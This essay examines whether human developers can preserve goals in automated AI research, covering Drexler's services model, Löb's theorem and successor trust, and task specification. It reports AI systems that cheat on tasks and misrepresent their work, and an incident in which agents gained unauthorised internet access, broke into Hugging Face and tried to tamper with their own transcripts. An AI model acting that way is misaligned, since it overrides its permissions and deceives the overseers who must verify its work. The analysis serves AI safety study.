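# Human developers as the holders of goals in automated AI research

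## AI research as a set of services, and the claim that people hold its goals

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to build other AI systems by proposing ideas, writing the code that tests them, running the experiments and interpreting the results. In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Much of the later literature on AI risk concerns what would happen to such a machine's goals during this process. A process of repeated improvement has value stability if it keeps serving the goals it started with, and it is hard to see what would guarantee this once each version designs the next.

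One reply to this worry is that people hold the goals, rather than AI systems. AI companies do their research through a pipeline of software systems and staff, and the staff decide what the pipeline is for. If AI systems only perform the tasks that people give them, and people review the results, then the people preserve the goals and no AI system has to do so while it improves itself. The reply has two strong points: it matches how laboratories describe their own work, and it would avoid some very hard theoretical problems. Whether it succeeds depends on how much the people in the pipeline can actually check.

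### How a model is built

A model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Developers produce the weights through training rather than writing them by hand. In training, the program makes a prediction about a piece of data, a formula scores the prediction, and an algorithm shifts each weight a little in the direction that would have improved the score. After enough repetitions, first on text and later on tasks with scorable answers, the model can do things that its developers have to discover by testing it. Engineers can read the training code line by line, but no one can yet read the weights of a large model in anything like that way.

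Developing a model involves a good deal of work before and after training. A laboratory's staff start with an objective, such as better performance at programming or lower computing costs. They think of changes that might help, write code to implement them, and collect or generate data. Because a full training run is slow and very expensive, they first try the changes on small models, in the hope that whatever helps a small model will also help a large one. During the full run, someone has to watch for signs of failure. The staff then test the model on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with scorable answers, and search for unwanted behaviour. Finally, someone decides whether to release the model or use it inside the laboratory, where it may help to build the next one.

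AI systems now contribute to nearly every step of AI research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) goes through the steps in turn and reports that models have predicted which of two research ideas will do better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts. Coding agents, which are models that can run programs and act on the results, write and debug experiments. Models also generate training data and help to find patterns in results. The evidence was thin on the supervision of large training runs, where staff rely on rules of thumb and quick interventions. Anthropic says AI systems have also saturated a benchmark in which they rerun the code and data behind a published paper to confirm its results. Fortune (2026) reported that several teams at OpenAI have stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems because agents now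 handle much of the troubleshooting.

The best systems can complete research tasks that take a human expert hours or days, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a paper with authors from OpenAI and Anthropic among others. The paper also says that the systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their own work. Misrepresentation is a particular problem for anyone who relies on people to judge the results, since people often learn about the results from the system that produced them.

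Suppose a laboratory asks its AI systems for a successor to its current model. A successor is a system that takes over work from an earlier one, or that a laboratory uses to build the next. The new model must be as capable as the current one but cost 20% less to train. The request is deliberately ordinary. The laboratory isn't asking for a more powerful model, and both requirements sound measurable.

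### One agent that rewrites itself, or many services

In the older picture of self-improving AI, the laboratory's model would handle this request by redesigning itself, so a single agent would both hold the goal and do the engineering. If it makes a small mistake and the new version pursues something slightly different, the new version has no reason to repair the mistake, because it judges further changes by the altered goal. It then designs a third version by that same goal. Such an agent has to preserve its goals through every revision with no outside reference to correct against, and errors that would be trivial in one step can add up over many.

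A more basic problem of trust arises even without self-rewriting. Whoever approves a successor is often approving something more capable than themselves, and a more capable system is valuable because it finds moves the approver would have missed. The approver therefore cannot check all the successor's choices in advance and needs some general reason to rely on it. This might be knowledge of how its makers built it, a long record of good behaviour, or, in an idealised version that logicians have studied, a proof. The successor-trust problem is how to find such a reason when the approver is the less capable party, whether that approver is an AI system approving its own replacement or a committee of people. Mistakes can also propagate, since a system with aims its developers did not intend could, as Chan, Winter and colleagues put it, "poison" the development of its successors.

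The most developed alternative to the self-rewriting agent comes from the engineer K. Eric Drexler. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler proposes thinking about AI in terms of services, meaning tasks that a system performs for a client. In a 2018 London talk of the same name, he said that a service does something somebody wants "in bounded time with bounded resources". An AI service in this sense acts on request and has no standing goal of its own. Drexler's favourite example is translation. A superb translation system might know a great deal of chemistry, history and human psychology, but it would still be a function that takes in one string of characters and gives out another. Once it had delivered the text, it would not try to bring about anything further.

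On this view, the laboratory's request goes to many systems. One proposes changes to the training method, another writes the code, and others prepare data, launch runs and score the results. Each system stops when its job is done. Any lasting goal belongs to the laboratory's principals, the people on whose behalf the research is done. They wanted a cheaper model and will decide whether the research produced one.

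### Drexler's account of research automation

Drexler observes that AI research already consists of loosely connected technical tasks, such as designing training algorithms, building benchmarks and searching for better network architectures, and that none of them requires a system that can do everything. If advances in AI make it possible to automate human tasks in general, they make it possible to automate these, one after another. Each improved tool then speeds up work on the rest. The result is recursive improvement, potentially very fast, in a body of technology, with no identifiable "self" that is improving and no need for any system to modify itself. This process can also produce useful agents. As automation proceeds, he expects human work to shift from implementation towards describing tasks and evaluating performance.

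There are two arguments that the services would not acquire lasting goals of their own. The first is that development is separate from use, so each released system can be a fixed piece of software that people test before they rely on it. The second is that hard optimisation for a bounded task leaves no computing resources for anything else, and whatever a system uses on unrelated schemes counts against it. The second argument seems right about waste, but it is much weaker against behaviour that scores well and that nobody wanted. If a service is scored on making experiments come out successfully, optimisation will favour faking success wherever faking is easier than succeeding, and because faking raises the score, it is not an unrelated scheme. The cheating sometimes seen in current systems is plausibly of this kind.

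In Drexler's account, people can also guide the work between making a request and judging the result, and he treats support for this guidance as a service in its own right. A good task description bounds the purpose, the scope of action, the resources and the permissible side-effects. For the cheaper model, these might be the 20% saving at equal capability, work confined to the laboratory's own code and machines, a fixed budget for experiments, and no change in how the model treats its users. Since nobody can write down everything they care about, other systems trained on news, law, fiction and history would fill the gaps by predicting what people approve or disapprove of, and would consult a person when the prediction was uncertain. Still other AI systems would criticise plans and watch their execution, and Drexler argues separately that collusion among the systems would be fragile. He acknowledges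 that the approval models can assess the consequences foreseen in a plan but may miss those that nobody predicted.

Competition pushes laboratories to remove people from any process they slow down, and if human involvement also makes the process safe, removing them makes it less safe. Drexler answers by dividing human involvement into three roles. Participation means acting inside the research loop, as an engineer does when debugging the training code, and it can slow the work. Guidance means setting objectives and assessing results, as a research director does when asking for the 20% saving and comparing the new model with the request. Monitoring means watching where information and computing power flow and what the delivered components can do, and intervening when something looks wrong. Participation is optional, and people can guide and monitor from outside the loop, so a laboratory could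 in principle run its basic research at full speed without giving up guidance or monitoring.

He also distinguishes basic research from applications. Basic research produces algorithms and tools for further research and need not affect the world directly. Applications act on the world, and most of the risks people worry about arise there, where human involvement is part of the job anyway.

In his account, guidance adds no delay because it works through feedback. People's assessments help train the components that do the research, or help the components that manage it direct resources, while the research continues. This is believable for steering, but much less so for acceptance, the decision to use an output, above all to deploy a new model or build further research on it. The services might deliver the cheaper model on a Monday, and the laboratory might want it doing research on Tuesday.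 If the research waits for approval, the approval is an action inside the loop, which makes it participation by his own definition, and it delays the research for as long as the checking takes. If the research does not wait, the decision comes after the laboratory has already built on the model. So a laboratory cannot require human approval without delaying the research, at least where each new system feeds straight into the next round.

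The conflict may be mild in practice. Training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues, and a week of review adds little to that. But they also point out that developers can put improved software back into the research process almost immediately, and might get round the length of training runs by repeatedly improving one model after its main training. A week of review would slow research more if more of its progress came in these ways.

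Research can also affect the world directly without being released as an application. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents were working on internal tests of their hacking ability, supposedly in isolation from one another. Chan, Winter and colleagues recount that the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, obtained internet access without authorisation, broke into Hugging Face (a company that hosts AI models and data) and attempted to tamper with their own transcripts. The episode does not refute Drexler, who claims only that research *need not* have direct effects on the world, but it does mean that a laboratory must build and maintain the separation between research and application.

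His own reservations support the same conclusion. He leaves the questions of what the misbehaviour might look like, and what monitoring and intervention it would require, to later experience and safety research. He argues that powerful development tools, used with balance, can lower the cost of safe products, but adds that this potential "by no means assures the desired outcome". He sees no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and he leaves for further study the conditions under which a collection of services might begin to behave like an agent. The 2019 report is therefore best read as showing that a certain division of labour is possible, but it does not supply the checks that would make that division safe.

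Drexler revised parts of this account in response to large language models, which became widespread only after he wrote it. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single general model now translates, writes code and answers medical questions. He regards this as compatible with the account because developers can fit a general model to a narrow role through further training or instructions. But he concedes that general agents now look easier to build than he had supposed, and that they are likely to be built despite their limited added value. He also concedes that a model that has learned to imitate many kinds of people can, given the wrong prompt, play the part of an agent with ambitions. He noted at the time that fast recursive research with people outside the loop had not yet happened.

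This change affects the reply about human goals more than it may seem to. The translation system in the 2019 report is safe partly because it can only translate. When a general model is instructed to clean training data, only its training, instructions and access permissions confine it to that task. These limits may hold, but someone has to establish that they do.

### The reply as an argument

Set out in steps, the reply runs as follows.

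1. People set the objectives of the research.
2. AI services carry out bounded tasks in pursuit of those objectives, and none of them has a standing goal of its own.
3. People accept or reject what the services deliver, including new models.
4. Therefore value stability rests with people, and no AI system has to preserve its goals through a process of self-improvement.

This is close to what the companies claim for themselves. "People still set our research priorities," OpenAI wrote in September 2026, adding that people also choose which findings to follow up and make the final call on expanding, halting or releasing a system. That amounts to premises 1 and 3. Anthropic has described three possible futures, and The Decoder reports that the company sees itself heading for the one where efficiency keeps rising while people retain control of direction. In that future, a company of 100 people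 might do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, which would make each employee answerable for the work of at least 100 people.

There is also reason to think that people will want to keep this authority. Drexler argues that a system able to make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so those in charge gain little by handing over the choice. Under time pressure, they could scan a menu of "presumably excellent options" and choose by instinct. Much depends on that presumption, because a person who can't tell good options from bad ones keeps the authority to decide but loses most of what made it worth having. *Atria Dawn*, a 2026 paper on agentic AI, describes the end point, in which researchers keep their authority while each decision rests on more agent work than one person can inspect closely, until they become reviewers who can only say "yes".

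The conclusion that value stability rests with people is ambiguous. It may mean that people are responsible for keeping values stable, or that they are able to do so. Premises about who sets objectives and who signs off establish only the responsibility. The original worry was about whether the goals survive, and only the ability to secure them would answer it. The principals' values could stay the same for twenty generations of models while the models drifted away from them, if each approval rested on a report that nobody could test.

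Closing the gap requires stronger premises. First, people must set objectives in enough detail that the important choices are not left to the services. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes a range from operational decisions in pursuit of human goals to AI agents choosing research directions on their own, and a laboratory could move along this range while still officially stating that people set the priorities. Second, the bounds on the services must hold for the whole pipeline as well as for each part. Third, people must be able to verify that the outputs they accept do what they asked, and nothing harmful besides, without relying on the claims of the system that made them. The definition of oversight that Chan, Padarath and colleagues use similarly requires both an understanding of the research process and informed control over it. A survey of AI research systems, *Autonomous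 Research Agents* (2026), finds that much of the field skips this verification and assumes that having a human anywhere in the loop is enough to verify an automated claim.

The example of the cheaper model shows how the difficulty can arise without anyone intending harm. Suppose the services find most of the saving by discarding training data that contributes little to benchmark scores. The research director receives the new weights, a computing bill that is 21% lower, test results level with the old model's, and a summary of what changed. She can confirm the saving from the accounts and have her staff rerun the tests. She cannot confirm as easily whether the new model is equal to the old one in situations that no test covers, or whether the discarded data included, for instance, the examples from which the old model had learned to admit its mistakes. Nobody had thought to list that behavior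 among the things to keep. If she approves the model, it takes over the laboratory's research tasks, including selecting training data for the next model.

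## What someone has to know before trusting a successor

The research director who must approve the cheaper model needs a reason to rely on it in situations that her tests did not cover. The strictest possible reason is a mathematical proof. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, spent several years working out when one reasoning system could prove that another was safe. They were studying AI systems that approve their own replacements, so their theorems do not apply directly to people. But the theorems define the difficulty precisely, and a human approver still faces some of it.

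### A parent that demands proof

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out the problem in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. An agent "tiles" if it is willing to build a successor of its own kind, which is willing to build another, and so on, as identical tiles cover a floor. In their model, the parent reasons in a formal theory, T, which is a set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. The parent can build a child that acts only on what T proves, but it will do so only if it can prove that the child's actions will be good.

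*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes a simple agent of this sort. It has a default action, such as doing nothing, and an intelligent component that suggests improvements on the default. Nobody has to trust this component, because each suggestion must come with a formal proof that the agent checks mechanically. The proof must show that the suggested action has at least as much expected utility as the default, which means that it is at least as good on average by the agent's own measure. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the suggested action, and otherwise it takes the default.

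It is easy to see from outside why such an agent does no worse than its default. Now suppose that the component suggests replacing the agent with a child of the same design. The parent has to give the same argument inside T:

1. The child will either take its default action or take one that T proves to be at least as good. The parent can establish this by reading the child's source code.
2. If T proves that an action is at least as good as the default, then it really is at least as good.
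3. Therefore whatever the child does will be at least as good as its default.

If the child's default is also no worse than the parent's, the replacement passes the test. Step 2 is a claim about T that the parent has to prove in T, even though it hardly seems to need an argument, since the parent already relies on T for everything else.

### Why a theory cannot vouch for itself

Let □φ stand for "T proves φ". To take step 2, the parent needs □φ → φ ("if T proves φ, then φ is true") for every φ of the form "this action is at least as good as the default". Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, states that if T proves □φ → φ, then T already proves φ. It holds for any theory T that can express ordinary arithmetic and describe its own proofs.

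The proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent, within T, to "if T proves L, then φ". L refers to itself, much as "this sentence is false" does, and logicians have a standard technique for constructing such sentences. The argument then has four steps.

1. If T proves L, then T also proves φ. A proof of L amounts to a proof of "if T proves L, then φ", and T can confirm that the proof of L exists, so the two together give φ. T can carry out this reasoning itself, and so T proves □L → □φ.
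2. By assumption, T proves □φ → φ. Combining the two, T proves □L → φ.
3. But □L → φ is just what L says, so T proves L.
4. T can confirm that it has proved L, so it proves □L. With □L → φ, this gives φ.

Now let φ be "0 = 1". Suppose T proves that if "0 = 1" is provable in T, then it is true. Then T proves that 0 = 1, so T is inconsistent. A consistent T therefore cannot prove □φ → φ for every φ. The case of "0 = 1" is a form of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency.

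Löb's theorem applies even if the parent needs T to be sound only about actions, and not about statements such as 0 = 1. If T proved that every action it certifies is at least as good as the default, then T would prove that *every* action is at least as good as the default, including the obviously terrible ones. In general, the parent can assert □φ → φ only where it can already prove φ for itself, and so doesn't need the child's judgement. Because of this limit, called the Löbian obstacle, a parent that reasons in an ordinary consistent theory cannot justify even a plainly safe rewrite if the new version makes its decisions by the same kind of proof.

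The simplest solution is to let the parent reason in a stronger theory than the child. For example, T₀ could be ZFC, and each later theory Tₙ₊₁ could add to Tₙ axioms stating that whatever Tₙ proves is true. A parent that reasons in T₇ can then take step 2 on behalf of a child that reasons in T₆. But the child can approve only a grandchild in T₅, and after seven replacements the line reaches T₀ and has to stop. Starting with a larger number only postpones this. Even a parent whose theory was stronger than every numbered theory would have to pick a numbered one for its child, and the countdown would begin there. Each generation can also prove less than the last. T₇ proves that T₆ is consistent, for example, which T₆ cannot do. Successors are usually meant to be more capable, so this is a poor solution.

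Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed an endless series of theories in which each justifies trust in the next, but the parent's theory also proves that a standard version of set theory is inconsistent, which mathematicians assume to be false. Fallenstein and Soares report a series with no false theorems. It allows rewriting to continue indefinitely, but only for claims of a certain form, such as the claim that at every future time some checkable condition will hold ("up to time *t*, the AI does not destroy the world"). Reasoned trust in an equal is therefore logically possible, but it can't rest on the unrestricted form of the natural argument that my successor reasons as I do, I reason soundly, and therefore my successor reasons soundly.

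They also give an example of an agent that trusts its successors too readily. Its goal is for a certain button to be pressed, at any time. It can press the button now or leave the decision to its next version, which will be identical and in the same situation. It reasons that the next version will either press the button or have a good argument that the button will be pressed later, so waiting does no harm. Every later version reasons the same way, and none ever presses it. This argument would work if T could prove its own soundness. An agent that reasons in ZFC cannot make the argument, and it presses the button because it cannot justify leaving the job to its successor. The problem does not depend much on formal logic, since it only requires enough trust in the next version. Paul Christiano and others devised a system that used probabilities instead of proofs to avoid the Löbian obstacle,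 but it turned out to have almost the same flaw.

### Judging a system smarter than oneself

Fallenstein and Soares chose formal proof as the best available model of a more general kind of reasoning, which is the subject of their *Vingean Reflection*. According to the abstract printed in MIRI's *New report* (2015), they did not expect real AI systems to decide everything by proof. The title *Vingean Reflection* refers to the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict what a smarter-than-human system would do.

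The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* puts the Vingean principle at the core of the successor-trust problem: if a parent could work out everything its successor would do, the successor would not be any smarter than the parent. This limitation does not depend on axioms and would remain even if someone completely overcame the Löbian obstacle.

It can be reasonable to rely on a successor without being able to predict exactly what it will do. *Vingean reflection*, an entry on the website LessWrong, gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess against Garry Kasparov. Its programmers did not know what moves it would make, but they had good reason to think it would try to win and be effective at it, because they understood how it searched through possible moves and replies. The research director is in a worse position. Deep Blue's programmers wrote the search themselves and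 the rules of chess define winning, whereas nobody wrote the cheaper model's weights or has written down everything the laboratory wants from it.

### Trust without proof

Löb's theorem is about proof, so an agent that only needs to think its successor is *probably* good might avoid the obstacle. Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that the theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not show that any probabilistic agent would tile. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives some results of this kind, which it calls "mathematical sketches".

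They define trust as follows: one decision-maker trusts another if, given the opportunity, it would not prefer to modify the other. The two may be the same agent at different times, and the definition is always relative to some range of possible modifications. The agents in their theorems maximise expected utility according to updateless decision theory, which recommends whatever action the agent would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it was in.

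One version of this theory selects a complete policy at once, with a response for every possible observation. If the world is fair, meaning that an agent's results depend on how it behaves and not on how it came to behave that way, then any policy that involves self-modification can be matched by one that produces the same behaviour without it and does equally well. So the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues do not find this very satisfying, because an agent that has already settled every future choice is not trusting anyone. This approach also violates the Vingean principle, since no realistic agent could work out all its responses in advance.

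Another version chooses one response at a time, without knowing exactly what it will choose later. This is closer to the original problem. But such an agent might want to modify itself just to coordinate its separate choices, and a theorem has to rule this out somehow. One of their theorems does so by assuming, roughly, that whenever a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of its individual actions also looks at least as good. They call this a "bold and unjustifiable assumption", because it comes close to assuming that the agent already approves of its own decisions. Their most informative theorem replaces it with five narrower assumptions:

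- A self-modification changes the agent's response to exactly one observation, and cannot force any further self-modification.
- Forcing a later response by self-modification has the same value as giving that response anyway.
- The agent expects that leaving a later choice to its own best calculation will be worth at least as much as the best choice it could have named in advance.
- The agent is certain that the later response which looks best by itself is also the one that fits best with its present action.
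- The agent knows what rule it decides by, although it need not know what the rule will tell it to do.

The proof uses these assumptions roughly in order. Suppose the agent is considering forcing one of its later responses. By the fairness assumption, if it were going to give that response anyway, it would do equally well by leaving itself alone. That outcome cannot be better than the best combination of a present action and a later response. The agent expects its own calculation to find a later response at least that good, it expects its ordinary decision rule to select the same response, and it knows it will follow the rule. So it gains nothing by interfering with itself.

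This is a real advance on assuming self-approval, but the paper calls the limits on self-modification severe. The assumption about leaving later choices to calculation requires the agent to know how good its next decision will be without knowing what the decision is. The paper compares this to a chess player who knows the value of the next move before finding it, and admits that it nearly breaks the Vingean principle. The agent must also hold probabilities about its own probabilities, which raises further problems of self-reference that the proof does not handle. The paper considers theorems of this sort still far from giving much practical advice.

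Demski and colleagues list the trust that people place in AI systems among the possible applications, but the agent in the theorem has two advantages that a research director lacks. It judges its later choices by the same utility function that will produce them, and it knows the rule behind them. The director does not know what decision rule the new weights implement, or whether anything in them corresponds to what she wants, and this is most of what she would like to find out. The theorem also does not depend on what the utility function is, so an agent with harmful goals would be just as content to leave itself unmodified.

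### A person in the parent's place

People do not reason in a fixed formal theory, so Löb's theorem does not apply to the research director. She can rely on experience, take a colleague's word, and accept a risk she cannot put a number on. People often trust those more capable than themselves. A hospital board appoints surgeons, although most of its members could not perform an operation or say in detail whether someone had performed it well. They go by the surgeon's training, past results and reputation among other surgeons. They also know a great deal about surgeons from being people themselves, including that a surgeon who cares about patients one day will very probably care about them the next.

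The director can obtain something like the training and the past results, but she has much less of the background knowledge. This makes it harder to judge from a good record how the model will behave in a new situation. The Vingean principle applies fully to her, because if she could foresee all the model's choices in selecting training data, she would not need the model to select it.

A person may also be tempted to argue that the new model should behave well because it is a cheaper version of the old one, which behaved well for a year. This is a reasonable inductive argument, but it is only as strong as the similarity between the models. In the example, the saving came from discarding data, and she has not examined how the models differ in that respect. She could ask the old model for its opinion, but it would then be in the position of the parent, and she would need a reason to trust its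 judgement of a successor as well as its ordinary work.

Human developers can fall into the paradox of the button too. A committee might approve a model after a quick review because it expects to review the next one more thoroughly, with better tools. If each later committee reasons the same way, the thorough review never happens, even though every decision looked reasonable at the time.

Small doubts also add up. Suppose that each approval has a 99% chance of being correct, independently of the others. The chance that twenty approvals are all correct is then about 82%. The figures are only illustrative, but they show why someone can be confident in one successor and less confident in a long line of them. Human approval has an advantage over the self-rewriting agent. The agent's later versions judge everything by their altered goals, whereas the director still has her old ones and can return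 to the previous version if she notices that a model has gone wrong. This helps only if she notices the error while she can still go back.

### Three questions about goals

The reply that people hold the goals was meant to make most of this unnecessary. Whether it does depends on what someone is asking: whether the service keeps its goals, whether the principals keep theirs, or whether the output the principals accept serves their goals.

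The reply deals well with the service's goals. On Drexler's account, a system that proposes a change to the training method and then stops has nothing it needs to pass on to later systems. The Löbian obstacle is a problem for an agent that must approve its own replacement, and no AI system in a pipeline of services has that job. However, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, point out that any agent that can act in versatile ways on the environment it belongs to can in principle modify itself, for instance by changing its own source code. A service that edits training code has similar access to the systems that will later do its job. So it matters a good deal that the service has no lasting goals, and calling it a service does not ensure this.

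The reply assumes that the principals' own goals last. That is reasonable for a project of a few months, but over several years staff leave, competitors force changes of plan, and the people in charge get more and more of their information from the systems they are supposed to direct. Demski and colleagues mention manipulation of people, alongside self-modification, as a way an AI system could get rid of safeguards. The principals' goals could also change without manipulation. For example, a director who reads fifty reports in which "capability" means a benchmark score may end up wanting benchmark scores.

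The reply shifts the successor-trust problem from the AI system to the director without answering the question about the output. In the example of the cheaper model, the services had no aims of their own and the director's goals did not change, but the model may still have lost its tendency to admit mistakes. Conversely, a system with goals that nobody intended might deliver a short program that works perfectly and that anyone can check. The director therefore cannot tell whether the output does what she wants just from knowing who has goals and whether those goals are stable.

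### Checking the product instead of its motives

Someone might reasonably object that this asks too much of the director. A customer who has properly tested a pump or a compiler doesn't need to know anything about the manufacturer's intentions. Likewise, if the director can test what the services deliver, she doesn't need to know what they are really trying to do. This is the best defence of the reply, and it is correct for much of the work in a laboratory.

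Someone who can verify a system's output directly does not need to trust the system. If it claims to have found the factors of a very large number, anyone can multiply them together to check, whether or not the system is honest. The director can likewise confirm the 20% saving from the accounts. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* notes that developers of autopilot software often go further and use formal methods. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, similarly proposes requiring a program that modifies itself to supply a proof with each modification. A proof removes the need for trust only for the properties that someone has thought to state.

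The defence also holds when the use of the output is so limited that failure would not matter much. In a well-designed system, a model that only sorts a list of documents for a person to read could do little worse than waste that person's time. Someone then has to establish only that the limits hold, which is normally easier than establishing that the model is good.

The defence fails when the output is a general-purpose decision-maker. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* contrasts a military drone with an artificial general. Existing program verification techniques could ensure that a drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but verifying a system that must run an entire war would be a different problem. The general has far more freedom, and its purpose is to come up with strategies nobody expected, so no one could list all the correct strategies in advance and check its choices against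 them. A large model that a laboratory uses for many kinds of research is more like the general than the drone.

Fallenstein and Soares's simple agent applies the engineer's defence by ignoring the motives of the component that suggests actions and checking only the proofs. This works for ordinary actions. It becomes difficult when the suggested action is to install another agent, because the check then has to cover decisions that the new agent has not yet made. A test of the cheaper model has the same limit, because the director learns what the model did on the test but wants to know what it will do next year.

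When a model builds other systems, developers can check each product instead of verifying the model itself, as long as the final products are things people can check. A model that only ever wrote short, readable programs would not need to be trustworthy. But if it builds another general model, developers face the same verification problem again, and they face it with every generation. A flaw may also pass through several generations before it has any effect that a test would catch, and by then the laboratory will have built a great deal on top of it.

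The director does not need certainty, since engineers approve things they can't verify completely. Nobody has proved that an airliner is safe in all weather, yet people have excellent grounds for boarding one. Those grounds are largely tests that resemble actual use, and an airliner behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it. Tests give weaker grounds for trusting a model that does research, because it will constantly meet tasks unlike the ones in its tests and may recognise when it is being tested.

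### Whether services stay bounded and under human direction

Drexler could reply that a laboratory does not have to accept general decision-makers, because bounded services can do the same work. The AI safety researchers Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah discussed this with him around the time of his 2019 report, and neither was convinced that services would stay bounded.

In *Comments on CAIS*, Ngo (2019) is sceptical about many of Drexler's conclusions about Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), Drexler's name for a collection of services that can between them perform any task. Ngo is broadly sympathetic to the claim that services will be able to replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before any single system can do nearly everything better than people. But he thinks the first system that can will most likely be an agent with open-ended goals. His main objection is that powerful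 services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

He argues in part that many tasks do not divide neatly. He gives the example of writing his comments, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and constantly revise it. It is hard to see how one service could hold that impression while another did the writing. He also argues that people who insist on specifying each module, or even on being able to understand it, will lose to those who let training find whatever structure works best. Since different jobs require many of the same abilities, it would often be cheaper to put those abilities into one system.

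Shah similarly expected structured collections of services to come first and well-integrated systems to replace them gradually as computing power and data increased. He was less worried than Ngo about the integrated systems' goals, and thought it reasonable to predict that systems specialised for bounded tasks would not search for long-term plans. But he was concerned that training might produce a system with a different internal goal from the one its developers intended. He was also concerned that some systems would keep learning or planning while in use, so someone who had tested a fixed version would not have tested the system now running.

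Drexler denied that a unified agent would be inherently more flexible or efficient. He thought it seemed that way because hiding all the machinery in an opaque box makes it look simple. The spread of general models has since supported Ngo and Shah's view on integration, as Drexler has partly conceded, but it doesn't settle whether training and permissions can keep such a model to one job.

Ngo and Drexler disagreed less about human direction than one might expect. Ngo imagines a chief executive who can no longer improve on one AI system's strategic advice or on how another carries it out. The company has no reason to keep paying this person, and it may end up handing its decisions to a consolidated system with an unlimited goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than the other threats they discussed.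 The same concern applies to the research director. If she cannot tell a good selection of training data from a bad one, her approval adds little but delay, which gives a company in a hurry a reason to stop requiring it.

Ngo worries most specifically about the service that coordinates the others. Someone or something has to decide which services to combine for a new task, and for difficult tasks this requires a broad understanding of the world, skilled planning, and enough time to carry out and monitor complicated plans. Ngo accepts that training can make many services naturally short-sighted and bounded, but he doubts that it would do so for the coordinator. If the coordinator had its own goals, it could use all the other services to pursue them. He guesses that Drexler would want to build the coordinator out of bounded services too, in which case their disagreement would be about whether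 the result could compete.

The request for a cheaper model shows why the overseer matters even if it has no goals of its own. The overseer has a task, a budget and a deadline, so it is bounded in Drexler's sense. But the task may last for months, and the instruction specifies only equal capability and a 20% saving. The overseer decides everything else, including which data the new model can do without.

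## Setting the task

The overseer has so much left to decide because software cannot yet act on the director's request. Someone must first supply at least five things. The objective describes what should change. The score measures progress towards the objective as a number, so a pipeline can compare thousands of attempts without a person judging each one. Constraints rule out some ways of raising the score. The budget limits computing power, money and time, and the stopping rule determines when the search ends and which attempt counts as the result.

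For the cheaper model, the director's staff might set the objective as a model that can replace the current one in all its uses. The score could be the reduction in training cost, counted only if the average result on the laboratory's forty usual benchmarks does not fall. The services may use only the laboratory's own code and machines. They get a fixed amount of computing power, and they stop after two months or as soon as they cut the cost by 20%. This is a reasonable instruction, and the services could start on it the same day. But the score guides their search, and it checks performance on only forty benchmarks, not in all the uses the objective covers.

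### What the request leaves open

A gap in the instruction does not hold up the work. A program that selects training data must keep or discard every document, whether or not anyone has told it which documents matter. If the instruction doesn't settle a choice, something else will, such as the effect on the score, the habits a general model acquired in its own training, or a setting left over from an earlier project. Often this is harmless and even welcome, since a competent engineer also fills in most of an assignment without asking. In this example, though, the services would make at least seven choices that the director might have cared about:

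1. They choose which capabilities count, probably by adopting the tests the laboratory already runs. The model's command of a language that no test covers can then decline at no cost to the score.
2. They choose how equal "equal" is. An average lets a gain in programming hide a loss on medical questions, and a separate rule for each test still needs some allowance for chance.
3. They choose what counts as cost. The 20% might leave out the failed experiments, or come from a design that is cheaper to train but takes longer to answer each question.
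4. They choose the training data. They could discard old documents, generate new ones with the current model and so copy its errors, or write exercises that closely resemble the benchmarks.
5. They choose which untested behaviours may change, including how readily the model admits mistakes and which requests it refuses.
6. They choose which candidate to submit. If they train 200 small variants and pick the best score, part of that score is luck.
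7. They choose what to tell the director. She may never hear that another version would have saved 17% and kept all the data.

The director could settle some of these with a sentence each. The fifth is harder because she can protect only the behaviours she thinks of. Forbidding every change other than the lower cost would rule out every candidate, since any retraining slightly alters a great many behaviours. Drexler's advice on task descriptions suggested a more moderate constraint, that the model should not change how it treats its users. That would cover admitting mistakes, but the constraint affects the search only if some test or reviewer checks whether the model meets it.

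### How much direction people still give

Assignments vary in how open-ended they are. Anthropic says its employees usually start by carrying out tasks that someone else specified. With more experience, they receive a goal and design the approach themselves, and the most senior decide which problems are worth working on. The company's recent figures suggest that its AI systems are moving from carrying out specified tasks to designing the approach to a given goal.

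In September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the main definitions from the index's scale, which comes from the research institute Epoch AI. At level 0, AI plays no part. At level 3 ("collaborates"), it can do large portions of a task under close human direction. At level 4 ("leads"), it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At level 5, it would identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution with no human involvement. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% was at the collaborating level or above. Anthropic found no work at level 5.

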